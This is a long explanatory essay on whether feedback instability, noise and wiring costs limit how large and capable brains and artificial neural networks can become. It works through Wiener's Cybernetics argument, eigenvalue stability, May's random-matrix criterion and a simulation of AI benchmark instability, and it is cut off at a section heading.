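# Whether stability limits how large and capable brains and artificial neural networks can become

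## Size, feedback, stability and noise

A neural network is a set of simple units that pass signals to one another through connections. Brains are neural networks of living cells, and most of today's AI systems are neural networks that exist as numbers in a computer. Species with larger brains tend to learn better, and AI developers have made their models much more capable by making them bigger. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* is about whether neurons face a hard limit on how much information they can process, and the same question arises for artificial networks.

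Stability may be one limit on how large and capable brains and artificial neural networks can become. A large network contains many slightly unreliable parts and many feedback loops, through which a unit's output influences its own later input. According to one argument, beyond a certain size disturbances circulate and grow instead of dying away, and errors accumulate faster than the extra units can correct them. Adding units would then give no benefit or make the network work less well. The argument draws on several sciences, but much of its mathematics already appears in a network with a single unit.

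### Units, connections and feedback

In most models, a unit multiplies each incoming signal by the strength, or weight, of its connection, adds up the results, and turns the total into an output. Positive weights excite the receiving unit and negative weights inhibit it. A network learns by changing its weights. In artificial networks, the weights make up most of the parameters, the adjustable numbers that developers count when they give a model's size.

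Signals in a feedforward network pass once from input to output, while the connections in a recurrent network form loops, so past activity affects present activity. In *Recurrent Neural Networks*, a lecture for MIT students, Fee (2018) turns a feedforward network into a recurrent one by adding connections among its output neurons. Timing, which Fee calls boring in the feedforward case, then becomes extremely important. Brains have many recurrent connections. A large language model is usually feedforward while it computes a single word, but each word becomes part of the input for the next, so producing a long answer also involves a loop.

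Feedback often keeps a system steady. In a steam engine's centrifugal governor, for example, spinning balls swing outward when the engine speeds up and close the throttle, which slows the engine again. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) explains that feedback can make a system insensitive to outside disturbances and to variation in its own parts. Feedback can also cause oscillation or runaway behaviour and bring in noise from sensors, meaning random variation in a signal that carries no information about what the signal represents.

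### One unit that feeds back on itself

Suppose a single unit receives its own last output as input, along with a little noise:

x(t+1) = g·x(t) + noise

Here x(t) is the unit's activity at step t, measured from its resting level. The number g is the gain, the factor by which the loop multiplies a signal on one pass. The noise is a fresh random number at each step, with an average of zero and a variance of s². (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so its square root gives the typical size of a fluctuation.)

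Without noise, raising the activity by 1 creates a disturbance that has size g^t after t steps, where g is the gain. With a gain of 0.9, about 0.35 of the disturbance remains after ten steps. With a gain of 1.1, it grows to 2.6 after ten steps and to 117 after fifty. A system is stable if small disturbances die away, so this one is stable when g is between 0 and 1 and unstable when g exceeds 1. A feedforward network of fifty layers, each with a gain of 1.1, would also multiply the disturbance by 117, but the growth would end at the last layer, whereas in a loop it would continue with every step.

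Negative gains make the activity swing from one side of its resting level to the other. The swings shrink if g is above −1 and grow if it is below. Fee's neurons respond continuously rather than in steps, so a feedback strength of −2 makes their response three times smaller and three times faster, and the activity stays stable. In the step-by-step model the correction arrives a whole step late, which suggests that loop delay, the time a signal takes to go once round the loop, affects stability.

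Now put the noise back. Each step multiplies the existing activity by g, which multiplies its variance by g², and then adds new noise with variance s². If the variance has settled at some value V, then V = g²V + s², and therefore

V = s²/(1−g²)

Penn State's *Time Series Basics* derives the formula this way for the loop, which statisticians call a first-order autoregressive model. A variance has to be positive, so the formula makes sense only when g lies between −1 and 1. The starting point makes no difference in the long run. In an example with a gain of 0.9, QuantEcon's *AR(1) Processes* starts the loop once far below its eventual average and once far above it, and both runs settle to the same average and spread.

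| Gain g | Steps for a disturbance to halve | Settled variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3s² |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3s² |
| 0.98 | 34 | 25s² |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50s² |

All four loops in the table are stable, but the variance in the last one is fifty times that of the noise added at each step. Noise can therefore be a problem well before a loop becomes unstable.

Running a loop at high gain also makes a steady signal stand out more clearly from noise. With a constant input h, activity settles at h/(1−g), so the loop multiplies the input by 10 at a gain of 0.9 and by 100 at 0.99. The typical noise fluctuation grows only about sevenfold at 0.99, because the loop averages over many steps and random pushes partly cancel. However, high gain also slows the loop's response. A loop that needs 69 steps to forget half of a disturbance also needs 69 steps to move halfway to the level set by a new input. In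 the one-variable model of a neural population in *Differences in temporal processing speeds between the right and left auditory cortex*, stronger excitatory feedback likewise makes activity last longer.

Living brains seem to operate at high gain. In *Between Perfectly Critical and Fully Irregular*, Wilting and Priesemann (2019) estimated how many further spikes (the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal) one extra spike triggers, on average, in the next 4 milliseconds. In recordings from monkeys, cats and rats, the median was 0.98 and the range was 0.963 to 0.998. In their model of 10,000 neurons, matched to a recording from a cat, 5.8 external spikes per time step sustained a firing rate that would have required 290 without feedback. The estimate depends on treating the activity as a simple branching process, in which each spike sets off others at random. The pattern of decay predicted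 by this process fitted 14 of the 21 experiments.

### Many units and the largest eigenvalue

In a network with more than one unit, certain patterns of activity each behave as if they had their own gain, though the network has no single gain. In Fee's example, recast here in steps, two units excite each other with a weight of 0.8. If both units start at 1, both are at 0.8 after one step and 0.64 after two. The pattern "both up together" keeps its shape while each step multiplies it by 0.8. If one unit starts at 1 and the other at −1, they move to −0.8 and 0.8, then to 0.64 and −0.64. That pattern also keeps its shape, but each step multiplies it by −0.8.

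Mathematicians call such a pattern an eigenvector and its multiplying factor an eigenvalue. They work out both from the connection matrix, a table that lists the weight from every unit to every other:

| | From unit 1 | From unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To unit 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| To unit 2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Any other state of this network is a mixture of the two patterns. If only the first unit is active, at 1, the network's state is half of one pattern plus half of the other, and each half shrinks at its own rate. Each pattern behaves like a one-unit loop with its eigenvalue in place of g. A single growing pattern makes the whole network unstable, so stability depends on the eigenvalue of largest size.

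Adding units can make a network unstable even if no connection becomes stronger. If three units all excite one another with a weight of 0.8, each receives two signals instead of one, and the pattern "all up together" has an eigenvalue of 1.6, which makes the network unstable. Halving every weight to 0.4 would bring the eigenvalue back to 0.8. Stability therefore depends on how connection strengths change as a network grows. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May derived a stability criterion relating connection strength to size for large systems with random connections.

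Eigenvalues can be complex numbers, which correspond to oscillating patterns. A network that changes continuously is stable if every eigenvalue has a real part below 1, as in *Firing rate homeostasis counteracts changes in stability of recurrent neural networks*. The threshold is 0 instead if the matrix already includes each unit's own decay. Eigenvalues also describe only what happens in the long run. If two units each have a self-loop of 0.5 and one drives the other with a weight of 10, both eigenvalues are 0.5, yet a disturbance of 1 in the driving unit becomes 10 in the other before it fades.

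Activity in a real network can't grow forever, because a neuron can fire only so fast. When an eigenvalue is above 1, the resting state is unstable, and what happens next depends on the connections. *Adaptation modulates effective connectivity and network stability* explains that activity settles into a stable state if the connections are symmetric, whereas asymmetric connections can produce chaos. Instability is not always a fault, and some networks make use of it. Fee shows that a unit with an eigenvalue of 2 and a ceiling on its output has two stable states, which it can use to store a memory. He also shows that two units that strongly inhibit each other can make a decision, because the one with the larger input wins.

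### Three things called instability

**Runaway activity** occurs while a network runs with its weights fixed. An epileptic seizure may be an example. *Critical slowing down as a biomarker for seizure susceptibility* (Maturana, Meisel and colleagues, 2020) treated the start of a seizure as a jump from one stable state to another. The team analysed 2,871 seizures in long-term recordings from electrodes on the brains of 14 patients. They looked for the warning signs that the one-unit loop shows as g approaches 1, which are larger variance and slower fading of disturbances. In nine patients the signs increased gradually over the tens of minutes to hours before seizures. In four, most seizures began while the signs were decreasing. A sudden push could tip the brain into a seizure without any slowing beforehand, so the theory can allow for these exceptions, but that makes it harder to refute.

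**Runaway learning** is instability in the weights. Most artificial networks learn by repeatedly moving each weight a small step in the direction that reduces error. Near the best value of a weight, each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηc, where η sets the size of the step and c measures how sharply the error curves. Learning is therefore a feedback loop with a gain of 1 − ηc. If ηc exceeds 2, the gain is below −1, and the weight overshoots by more each time. Even a feedforward network, which has no loops when it runs, can fail this way during training. Learning can also affect the stability of a network's activity, because it changes the connection matrix. According to *Eigenvalue spectra of large correlated random matrices* (2016), the correlations that learning creates between connection strengths can have a major effect on a network's stability.

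**Accumulated error** can occur even when activity and weights are both well behaved. A navigator who estimates a ship's position only from its speed and heading carries each hour's small mistake over in full to the next estimate, as in the one-unit loop with g equal to 1. The variance keeps growing, from s² after one step to 100s² after a hundred, so the typical error grows tenfold. Sighting land lets the navigator correct part of the error, which brings g below 1. Errors also persist in a network with an eigenvalue of exactly 1, which Fee describes as a memory because it holds its activity after the input has gone.

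### Size, useful size and intelligence

The size of a network can mean its number of units, connections or parameters, which can grow at different rates. A network of n units has n(n−1) possible connections from one unit to another, so doubling the units roughly quadruples the possible connections. The actual number of connections depends on the connectance, the fraction of possible connections that are present.

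A system reaches its useful size when adding units no longer improves what it can do. Raman and O'Leary (2018), in *Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits*, showed how noise can create such a limit. They trained networks of different sizes to reproduce the outputs of a small feedforward network with random weights. Every trained network was large enough to do this perfectly, and the larger ones had spare units and connections. All of them learned from an imperfect error signal. With reliable connections, larger networks learned faster and ended with less error, but when the researchers added a small amount of independent noise to every connection, performance improved with size up to a point and then declined. The University of Cambridge's *Does a bigger brain make you smarter?* calls that point a "sweet spot".

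The mathematics behind the result is short. Between one error signal and the next, the average squared speed at which the weights move is

a² + b² + c²·N/T

where a is movement that reduces the error, b is movement that has nothing to do with the task, c is the noise in each connection, N is the number of connections and T is the time between error signals. Only the last term contains N. As a network grows, more and more of the movement is random, and on a curved error surface random movement undoes progress.

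Raman and O'Leary derived this result from models and did not measure the useful size of any real brain. They also note that artificial networks lack the unavoidable noise of biological synapses, since a weight in a computer's memory stays the same unless training changes it. In their analysis, larger networks always learn better than smaller ones when that noise is absent. Useful size also differs from the size at which a network becomes unstable. In their simulations, larger feedforward networks did worse even though they had no loops that could make activity grow uncontrollably.

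How large a circuit can usefully be depends on the task. A circuit may be larger than is useful for a simple task while its extra connections would still help with a harder one. A limit on one skill therefore does not establish a limit on intelligence, which concerns many tasks. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and arrived at "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Other definitions stress abstract thinking or the capacity to learn, and an IQ score is little help in comparing a rat with a computer because it only ranks a person against other people. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities a system has, and their definition does not require particular hardware.

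## The argument for a limit, from Wiener to the present

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made an early case that a brain can be too large. He made it in chapter VII of *Cybernetics* (1948), the book that named the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The chapter is about mental illness, which Wiener compares with breakdowns in computers and telephone exchanges. He said at the start that he was not a psychiatrist and that readers who drew conclusions about specific disorders did so at their own risk.

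Wiener began from the biologist D'Arcy Thompson's idea that every form of organisation has a size beyond which it stops working. Air reaches an insect's tissues by diffusing through tubes, so the length of the tubes limits how large an insect can be. As a skyscraper gets taller, the lifts to its upper storeys take up more of the floors below. A telephone exchange also has a size limit if engineers keep building it to the same plan. Wiener thought the human brain was near such a limit, for reasons involving feedback, long chains of neurons and a shortage of long-distance fibres.

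### Circulating activity

Wiener wrote that activity travelling round a loop in a large system of neurons can hardly stay stable for long. It either dies out, as a passing thought does, or draws in more and more neurons until too few remain for normal thinking. He suggested that uncontrollable worry in anxious patients is activity spreading in this way. If it lasts, it also alters permanent memory and becomes harder to stop.

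Wiener gave no equation for this, but the one-unit loop behaves in much the same way, since even the slightest change in the loop would move its gain away from exactly 1. Real neurons allow a third outcome, in which activity grows to a ceiling and stays there, as in Fee's two-state unit.

Wiener also did not show that activity is more likely to spread in a larger network. Whether it is depends on how connection strength changes with network size, which the psychiatrist Ross Ashby later investigated in random nets.

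### Long chains of stages

A telephone call in the 1940s went through several stages of switching, and at any stage the lines could all be busy. If there are n stages, and each succeeds independently with probability q, the call succeeds with probability

p = q^n

Each stage must therefore succeed with probability p^(1/n). For three in four calls to get through five stages, each stage has to work about 95% of the time. The five-stage column below repeats Wiener's calculation with an extra decimal place, and the last column applies the same formula to a chain of fifty stages.

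| Calls that get through | Success needed at each of 5 stages | Success needed at each of 50 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| 75% | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 87.1% | 98.6% |

Wiener concluded that a system with many stages shows no obvious signs of trouble until traffic reaches a critical level, and then collapses. Human behaviour probably depends on longer chains of neurons than that of any other animal, so people would work close to the point of overload. Extra traffic, an injury that removes channels, or worry that occupies them could push a person past that point. Wiener thought the highest mental processes used the longest chains, so they would fail first.

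The formula shows that longer chains need more reliable stages, but not that the collapse is sudden. For the share of successful calls to fall from 90% to 50%, the failure rate at each stage must rise from 2.1% to 12.9% in a chain of five, and from 0.2% to 1.4% in a chain of fifty. Both are increases of six or seven times, so the long chain is no more sensitive than the short one to a proportional rise in failures. A sudden collapse has to come from the way failures depend on traffic. An exchange blocks almost no calls until nearly all its lines are in use, and then it blocks a great many. Wiener had no measurements of anything similar in neurons. To show that higher processes use longer chains, he said that a slight rise in temperature helps higher processes more than simpler ones, but he cited no experiment.

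The calculation also assumes that one failed stage ruins the result. Earlier in the chapter, Wiener describes how computer engineers avoid this: they give every operation to three separate mechanisms and accept the answer on which at least two agree. He thought that the brain probably does something similar. Suppose each mechanism fails 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that two or more fail together is

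3(0.05)² − 2(0.05)³ ≈ 0.7%

This redundancy raises the success rate over five stages from 77% to 96%. It requires three times as many mechanisms, plus something to compare their outputs, and it helps much less if the mechanisms tend to fail at the same time.

### Cells and long-distance fibres

Wiener's geometric argument compares two brains that differ in size but have the same shape and the same proportions of grey matter, which contains the cell bodies, and white matter, which consists mostly of long fibres. Cell bodies have the same volume and fibres the same thickness in both brains. The number of cell bodies then grows with the cube of the brain's linear size, but the number of long-distance fibres grows only with the square, because it depends on the area of a cross-section.

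A brain twice as long, wide and high would have eight times as many cells and four times as many long-distance fibres. If the cells were as active as before, each fibre would have to carry twice the traffic. More generally, traffic per fibre grows with the cube root of the number of cells, so with a thousand times as many cells, each fibre would have to carry ten times the traffic.

Later measurements come close to Wiener's rule. Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, compared brain scans from 14 primate species, whose cerebrums ranged from 2.6 cm³ in the Senegal galago to an average of 905 cm³ in humans. They also measured the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. For every 1 cm² of callosum in cross-section, galagos have 90 cm² of cortex, chimpanzees 132 cm² and humans 211 cm². The human cerebrum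 has about 350 times the volume of the galago's, so Wiener's rule would predict a callosum about 50 times as large in cross-section. Given the area of cortex in each species, the human callosum is actually about 60 times as large.

His assumptions hold up less well. Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, compared the cortex of five rodent species with that of primates. In primates, neuron density hardly changes as the number of neurons rises, which fits Wiener's assumption that cells stay the same size. In rodents, the density falls steeply, which suggests that the neurons get bigger. In both groups, white matter grows faster than grey matter as the cortex gains neurons, whereas Wiener assumed their proportions stay fixed.

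Long fibres therefore take up a larger share of larger brains. In the scans by Ardesch and colleagues, white matter made up 37% of the galago's cerebrum and 48% of the human's. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, also finds that white matter grows disproportionately as primate brains get larger, a trend that underlies Hofman's proposed limit on brain size.

Larger brains also have a higher proportion of short connections. Those spanning less than a fifth of the brain's length made up 36% of connections in the galago and 60% in humans. If each region does more of its work locally, traffic on the long fibres need not rise as fast as Wiener calculated. The scans don't show whether large brains need fewer long connections or have no room for more. They also trace fibres indirectly, so they miss some real connections and produce some false ones.

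### The connection between the hemispheres

Wiener claimed that in a brain as large as a human's, the direct connections between the hemispheres are so few "that they are of very little use", so signals would have to take long, unreliable routes through the brain stem. He used this to explain why many left-handed children began to stutter when their parents made them use the right hand.

Wiener concluded that the human brain is "probably too large already" to use everything in it efficiently. He compared it with the huge nose horns of the titanotheres, an extinct group of mammals, and wondered whether it too might lead to extinction. But he wrote that inefficiency "partly" cancels the gain from a larger brain, so by his account some gain remains and the human brain has not passed its useful size.

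Others besides Wiener thought little of the callosum. Voneida, in *Roger Wolcott Sperry*, recalls two jokes from the period. The psychologist Karl Lashley reportedly said that its main function might be to carry epileptic seizures from one hemisphere to the other. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch reportedly said that it might only stop the hemispheres from falling into each other.

Sperry's own experiments changed this view. Surgeons had cut the callosum and smaller connections in some patients to control severe epilepsy. *Some effects of disconnecting the cerebral hemispheres* (Sperry, 1981) explained that these patients could usually get through a conversation or a routine medical examination without anyone noticing. But when Sperry's team showed something to only one hemisphere, the other knew almost nothing about it. Each had its own perceptions and memories. The right hemisphere,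 which Wiener and most neurologists had considered minor, understood spoken words and did better than the left on many spatial tasks, so Wiener was also wrong to treat it as largely idle in higher thought.

A recent comparison is even harder to reconcile with his claim. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three patients with a completely severed callosum and one who still had about 1 cm of it. In one task, the experimenter touched a finger and the patient had to indicate the same place, either on that hand or on the opposite one. One patient with a fully severed callosum was right 26 out of 26 times on the same hand but 4 out of 30 on the opposite hand. The patient with the remaining centimetre was right 10 out of 10 times in both conditions, and he showed no sign of disconnection in tests of vision, language or spatial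 ability.

The callosum can apparently do a good deal with a small fraction of its fibres. But the team tested only one patient, about six years after surgery, when his brain had had time to reorganise. Simple bedside tasks also can't measure how much information crosses or how quickly.

Wiener may have been partly right about detours through the brain stem. Sperry found that emotional reactions spread from one hemisphere to the other, apparently by that route, even when the patient could not name their cause. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers who disagree about split brains, reports that patients can detect and locate a stimulus anywhere in their field of view and respond with either hand. Deeper brain structures may carry that information, or one hemisphere may pick up cues from small movements that the other causes. The review also describes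 a broad loss of integration after surgery, so these routes are a poor substitute for the callosum.

### A simulated limit for AI

In *Over the Edge of Chaos?*, Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024) applied the argument to artificial networks. They proposed that excess complexity could keep AI from reaching artificial general intelligence, the ability to learn and apply knowledge about as broadly as a human does. They argued that brains have mechanisms that keep their complexity under control, and that AI systems might become unstable because they lack such mechanisms. They explored this idea by simulating imaginary AI systems.

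Each system in the simulation is a set of n scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models. A score Pᵢ runs from 0 to 1. The system's complexity C is the weighted average of its scores:

C(t) = (1/n) Σ wᵢPᵢ(t)

The weights wᵢ were all equal in the simulations. As long as C is below a threshold, C_max, each score follows the rule

Pᵢ(t+1) = Pᵢ(t) + N(μ, 0.01)/(1 + Pᵢ(t))

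where N(μ, 0.01) is a random number with an average of μ and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.01. The value of μ varies at random between 0 and 0.05, so scores tend to rise, though more slowly as they get higher. Once C passes the threshold, a different rule takes over:

Pᵢ(t+1) = Pᵢ(t) + v·N(0, σ)

Here σ sets the size of the random changes and v is a "volatility factor" that multiplies them. In the general form of the model,

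v = exp(1 + (C − C_max)/C_max)

so v is about 2.7 at the threshold and rises with complexity. For the simulations, the team instead gave each benchmark a fixed random v between 0 and 1. Any score that would leave the range from 0 to 1 stops at the boundary.

Above the threshold, the second rule sets the average change in scores to zero, so they no longer tend to rise, and makes them fluctuate by an amount that depends on v and σ. Susnjak and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8, which they call "an arbitrary marker". If they had chosen 0.5, these changes would have started at 0.5. Without the second rule, the systems would have kept improving towards perfect scores. The simulation therefore illustrates what a limit might look like but doesn't provide evidence that one exists.

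The model also has little to do with size. Its equations contain no units, connections or gains, and it uses "complexity" to mean the average score. Adding benchmarks made the simulated averages steadier, because independent fluctuations partly cancel.

The more practical part of the work is a detector that looks for the onset of instability in the spread of benchmark scores. In new simulations, it found the change within ten steps about 96% of the time with twenty benchmarks and 63% with two. The simulations are a fair test of whether the detector can find such a change when there is one, and developers could try it on real systems.

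The team doubted that the language models of 2024 would reach general intelligence, but instability was not their main reason. They thought the models were more likely to level off before reaching the threshold, because the models reasoned and planned poorly and good training text was running out. Some of that evidence is now out of date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists AI systems that help write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them.

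In the journal version of their work, Susnjak, Mcintosh and colleagues (2026) compared their detector with two established methods and linked their theory to the "jagged frontier" of language models, which can be excellent at one task and poor at another that seems no harder. They argued that crossing a critical threshold could make this unevenness much sharper. But jaggedness is a difference between tasks at one time, whereas the simulated systems become erratic because the same score changes over time. Gaps in the training data could also make a model jagged without any instability. Better evidence would be a series of real networks, trained in the same way, whose scores became more erratic with size.

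### The argument in five premises

Wiener had a mechanism but few measurements, and the simulation has a threshold but no mechanism. A complete argument for a limit needs five premises:

1. More capability requires more interacting units.
2. Adding units makes feedback unstable unless something compensates.
3. Noise and errors accumulate as a network grows.
4. Compensating for instability and error eventually costs more than the extra size gains.
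5. A limit on one network is a limit on intelligence.

Instability and accumulated error are separate problems, as Raman and O'Leary's feedforward networks showed. The argument requires only one of them, but it requires all three of the other premises.

**More capability requires more interacting units.** A network that became much better at a wide range of tasks without adding units would count against this premise. A gain in efficiency alone might not. In one model that Ord discusses, the total amount of AI labour is the available computing power multiplied by the AI's efficiency, so doubling the efficiency doubles the labour without any individual system having to become more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion". A defender of the premise could also accept that better design helps for a while but say that size matters once those improvements run out.

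**Adding units makes feedback unstable unless something compensates.** A large, stable network does not refute this, because something may be compensating. A counterexample would need a way to add interacting units that leaves the largest eigenvalue unchanged without weakening connections, slowing the network or adding controls. The qualification "unless something compensates" makes the premise easy to defend, but the argument for a limit then depends mostly on the claim about the drawbacks of compensating.

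**Noise and errors accumulate as a network grows.** Researchers could refute this premise by showing that errors in a network's output stay level or fall as they add units or lengthen its chains of steps. Independent noise tends to average out, and Wiener's three mechanisms catch most isolated failures. The premise is more plausible for correlated noise and for mistakes the system doesn't check.

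**Beyond some size, the losses from compensation exceed the gains from growth.** Most of the argument depends on this premise. As Wiener's skyscraper shows, a limit exists only if the extra compensation that more units require at some point cancels the entire benefit of adding them. A fixed proportion of overhead doesn't do this. If two of every three mechanisms exist only to catch errors, a larger machine still has more mechanisms left for useful work. Even a rising proportion may not be enough. White matter takes up a larger share of the human cerebrum than of the galago's, but the rest of the human cerebrum is still nearly 290 times as large as the rest of the galago's.

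The word "eventually" also makes the premise hard to test. Ord gives a standard equation for growth that levels off,

growth rate = kA − kA²/K

where A is capability, k sets the speed of growth and K is the ceiling. When A is 1% of K, growth is only 1% slower than it would be with no ceiling at all, so a long record of steady improvement can't rule out a limit further on. If the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the present level, it may also make little practical difference. The premise becomes testable only if someone predicts the size at which costs will overtake gains. A network that grew well past that size and continued to improve would refute the prediction.

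**The argument assumes that a limit on one network is a limit on intelligence.** This would be false if a group of networks could do what no single network of any size could, or if a different design had a higher limit. Wiener's own example, a telephone exchange, is limited only if its plan stays the same. But he did not assume that joining many minds would help. In the next chapter of *Cybernetics*, he argues that a group may have more or less information than its members, and that large communities share less of it than small ones. His main explanation is that a few rich and powerful people control the press and radio, a problem that a group of connected networks need not have.

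## Whether adding connections makes a network unstable

According to premise 2, adding units makes feedback unstable unless something compensates. Ross Ashby studied this question in random networks in a 1950 paper, "The Stability of a Randomly Assembled Nerve-network" (listed in Asaro 1999, *Bibliography*). Random networks are a useful starting point because nobody has arranged their connections to keep them stable, so they isolate the effect of size.

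### Gardner's random systems

Ashby later guided a computer study of the question at the University of Illinois. Gardner (1968), in *Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems*, generated random systems of two to ten variables and counted how many were stable. In each system, every variable changes at a rate that depends on all the others:

rate of change of xᵢ = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + ... + aᵢₙxₙ

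The weight aᵢᵢ is a variable's effect on itself. Gardner drew it at random from −1.0 to −0.1 in steps of 0.1, so it is always negative and each variable would return to rest if left alone. The other weights are links between variables. Gardner drew these from −1.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and changed the probability of zero to vary the share of absent links. Since the matrix includes each variable's own decay, a system is stable if all the matrix's eigenvalues have negative real parts.

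Gardner expected any instability to come from feedback loops. If x₃ affects x₂ and x₁, and x₂ affects x₁, but nothing runs the other way, then x₃ fades by itself, x₂ fades once x₃ has gone, and x₁ fades last. The system is stable however strong its links are. More links mean more loops, and a larger system with every link present has far more of them. The share of such systems that were stable fell quickly with size:

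| Variables, all linked to one another | Systems tested | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 192 | 75% |
| 3 | 152 | 55% |
| 4 | 49 | 33% |
| 5 | 36 | 25% |
| 6 | 54 | 6% |

Removing links made the systems more likely to be stable. With four variables, the share of stable systems rose gradually, from 33% with every link present to 65% with half absent and 97% with three-quarters absent. In larger systems the change was abrupt. None of the ten-variable systems was stable when 82% to 86% of links were absent, half were stable at 87%, and all were stable from 88% to 91%. Gardner put the threshold at about 85%. Checking one ten-variable system took an IBM 7094 computer more than a minute, so Gardner sampled only the range from 82% to 91%. The claim that denser ten-variable systems are almost never stable therefore relies on the trend in smaller systems, though that trend is very regular.

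Gardner and Ashby published the finding in *Nature* in 1970. They stated it in terms of connectance, the percentage of possible links that are present, so a system with 85% of its links absent has a connectance of 15%.

### May's criterion

Robert May turned the computer result into a formula in 1972. At the time, most ecologists believed that complexity makes an ecosystem more stable. Dunne's *Diversity/Complexity/Stability* traces this belief back to at least 1880. One argument was that if a food web has many routes for energy and loses one, energy can still flow through the others.

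May considered n units that each return to rest at a rate of 1 when left alone. Any possible link exists with probability C, the connectance. The strengths of the links are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. *Stability of large ecological communities*, a set of lecture notes, derives May's result from the circular law, a theorem about large random matrices. If the entries of an n-by-n matrix are independent random numbers with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, its eigenvalues, plotted as complex numbers, fill a disc of radius √n centred on zero. The rest takes three steps:

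1. If absent links count as zeros, the variance of an entry is Cσ² instead of 1. That makes a typical entry σ√C times as large as in the theorem, so the disc has a radius of σ√(nC).
2. Each unit's own decay shifts every eigenvalue to the left by 1, so the centre of the disc moves to −1.
3. The network is stable if the whole disc lies to the left of zero, which requires

σ√(nC) < 1

The square root appears because positive and negative inputs partly cancel. The typical size of the total input to a unit with nC random inputs therefore grows with √(nC) rather than nC. σ√(nC) is roughly the gain of the whole network, and the stability condition is the same as for the one-unit loop.

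Only the distribution's average and variance matter in a large network, not its shape. The formula also gives a fair estimate for small networks. Gardner's variables had an average decay rate of 0.55, and the links that were present had a σ of about 0.62. With a decay rate of 0.55 instead of 1, the formula gives a critical connectance of 8% for ten variables, compared with about 13% in Gardner's samples.

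If σ is 0.05 and each unit is connected to 10% of the others, the critical size is 1/(σ²C), or 4,000 units. The last column of the table shows what happens if each unit instead has 100 inputs, whatever the size of the network.

| Units | Inputs per unit at 10% connectance | σ√(nC) at 10% connectance | σ√(nC) with 100 inputs per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
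| 16,000 | 1,600 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 15.8 | 0.5 |

So stability depends on the number of inputs each unit receives, nC, and on their strength, not on the number of units in itself. The limit for a ten-variable system was about 12 links, and Gardner had wondered how many a twenty-variable system could have and still be stable. Extending the results one way gave 5 links and another way gave 38, which Gardner thought more plausible. If the number of inputs per variable has to stay the same, the limit is about 24.

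Premise 2 is therefore wrong if it means that any network becomes unstable as it gains units, but it is right about random networks in which each new unit connects to a fixed fraction of the rest at a fixed strength. Brains don't come close to keeping that fraction fixed. *Contraction Properties of the Global Workspace Primitive* (Ennis, Kozachkov and Slotine, 2023) puts the connectance of the human brain at about 0.00001%. With 86 billion neurons, that is still around 8,600 inputs per neuron, so σ would have to be below about 0.011 for stability.

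The formula also assumes that excitation and inhibition cancel on average. If every link in the example were excitatory with a strength of 0.05, the pattern in which all units rise together would have an eigenvalue of about 0.05 × nC before subtracting decay. This eigenvalue would grow in proportion to the number of inputs rather than its square root, so the network would become unstable at about 200 units instead of 4,000.

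### Units with thresholds and ceilings

May's formula describes small disturbances around a resting state, but neurons also have a threshold below which they don't fire and a maximum firing rate. Ashby, Heinz von Foerster and C. C. Walker studied thresholds in "Instability of Pulse Activity in a Net with Threshold" (1962).

A small calculation shows how a threshold can make activity unstable. Suppose each unit receives connections from five others chosen at random, and fires if at least three of them fired in the previous step. If a fraction p of the units fired in that step, the fraction that fires next is

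10p³(1−p)² + 5p⁴(1−p) + p⁵

If exactly half the units fire, half will fire in the next step too. But if 45% fire, the share falls to 41%, 33%, 20%, 6% and then less than 1% over the next five steps. If 55% fire, it rises to nearly 100% just as quickly. This is close to Wiener's account of circulating activity.

More inputs make the balance point less stable. A small departure from 50% grows by a factor of 1.9 per step with five inputs and a threshold of three, 4.0 with 25 inputs and a threshold of 13, and 8.0 with 101 inputs and a threshold of 51. Quadrupling the inputs roughly doubles the factor, the same square-root rule as in May's formula. However, this network has no inhibition. Inhibition that increased with activity could hold the network at an intermediate level.

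In 1988 the physicists Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers worked out what happens in a random network with both excitation and inhibition, whose units respond smoothly and level off. Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2023), in *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, give the model as

rate of change of xᵢ = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ) + input to unit i

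The function tanh is almost a straight line for small signals and always stays between −1 and 1. The connections Jᵢⱼ are random with an average of zero and a variance of g²/n, so g corresponds to May's σ√(nC) when every connection is present. Without outside input, activity in a large network dies away if g is below 1. If g is above 1, the resting state is unstable and the network becomes chaotic, meaning two runs that start from almost identical states soon become very different.

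In a large network, the average squared activity per unit stays nearly constant while the pattern of activity keeps changing. Steady states still exist, and their number grows exponentially with the number of units, but all of them are unstable. Stubenrauch and colleagues found that the network passes close to some of these states and is partly attracted to them as it passes.

Chaos is a milder failure than runaway activity, but it still makes a network's responses hard to reproduce. In the model, giving the units constant random inputs from outside the network raises the value of g at which chaos begins, so a network that is chaotic without input may behave predictably when the input is strong enough.

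### Weaker connections

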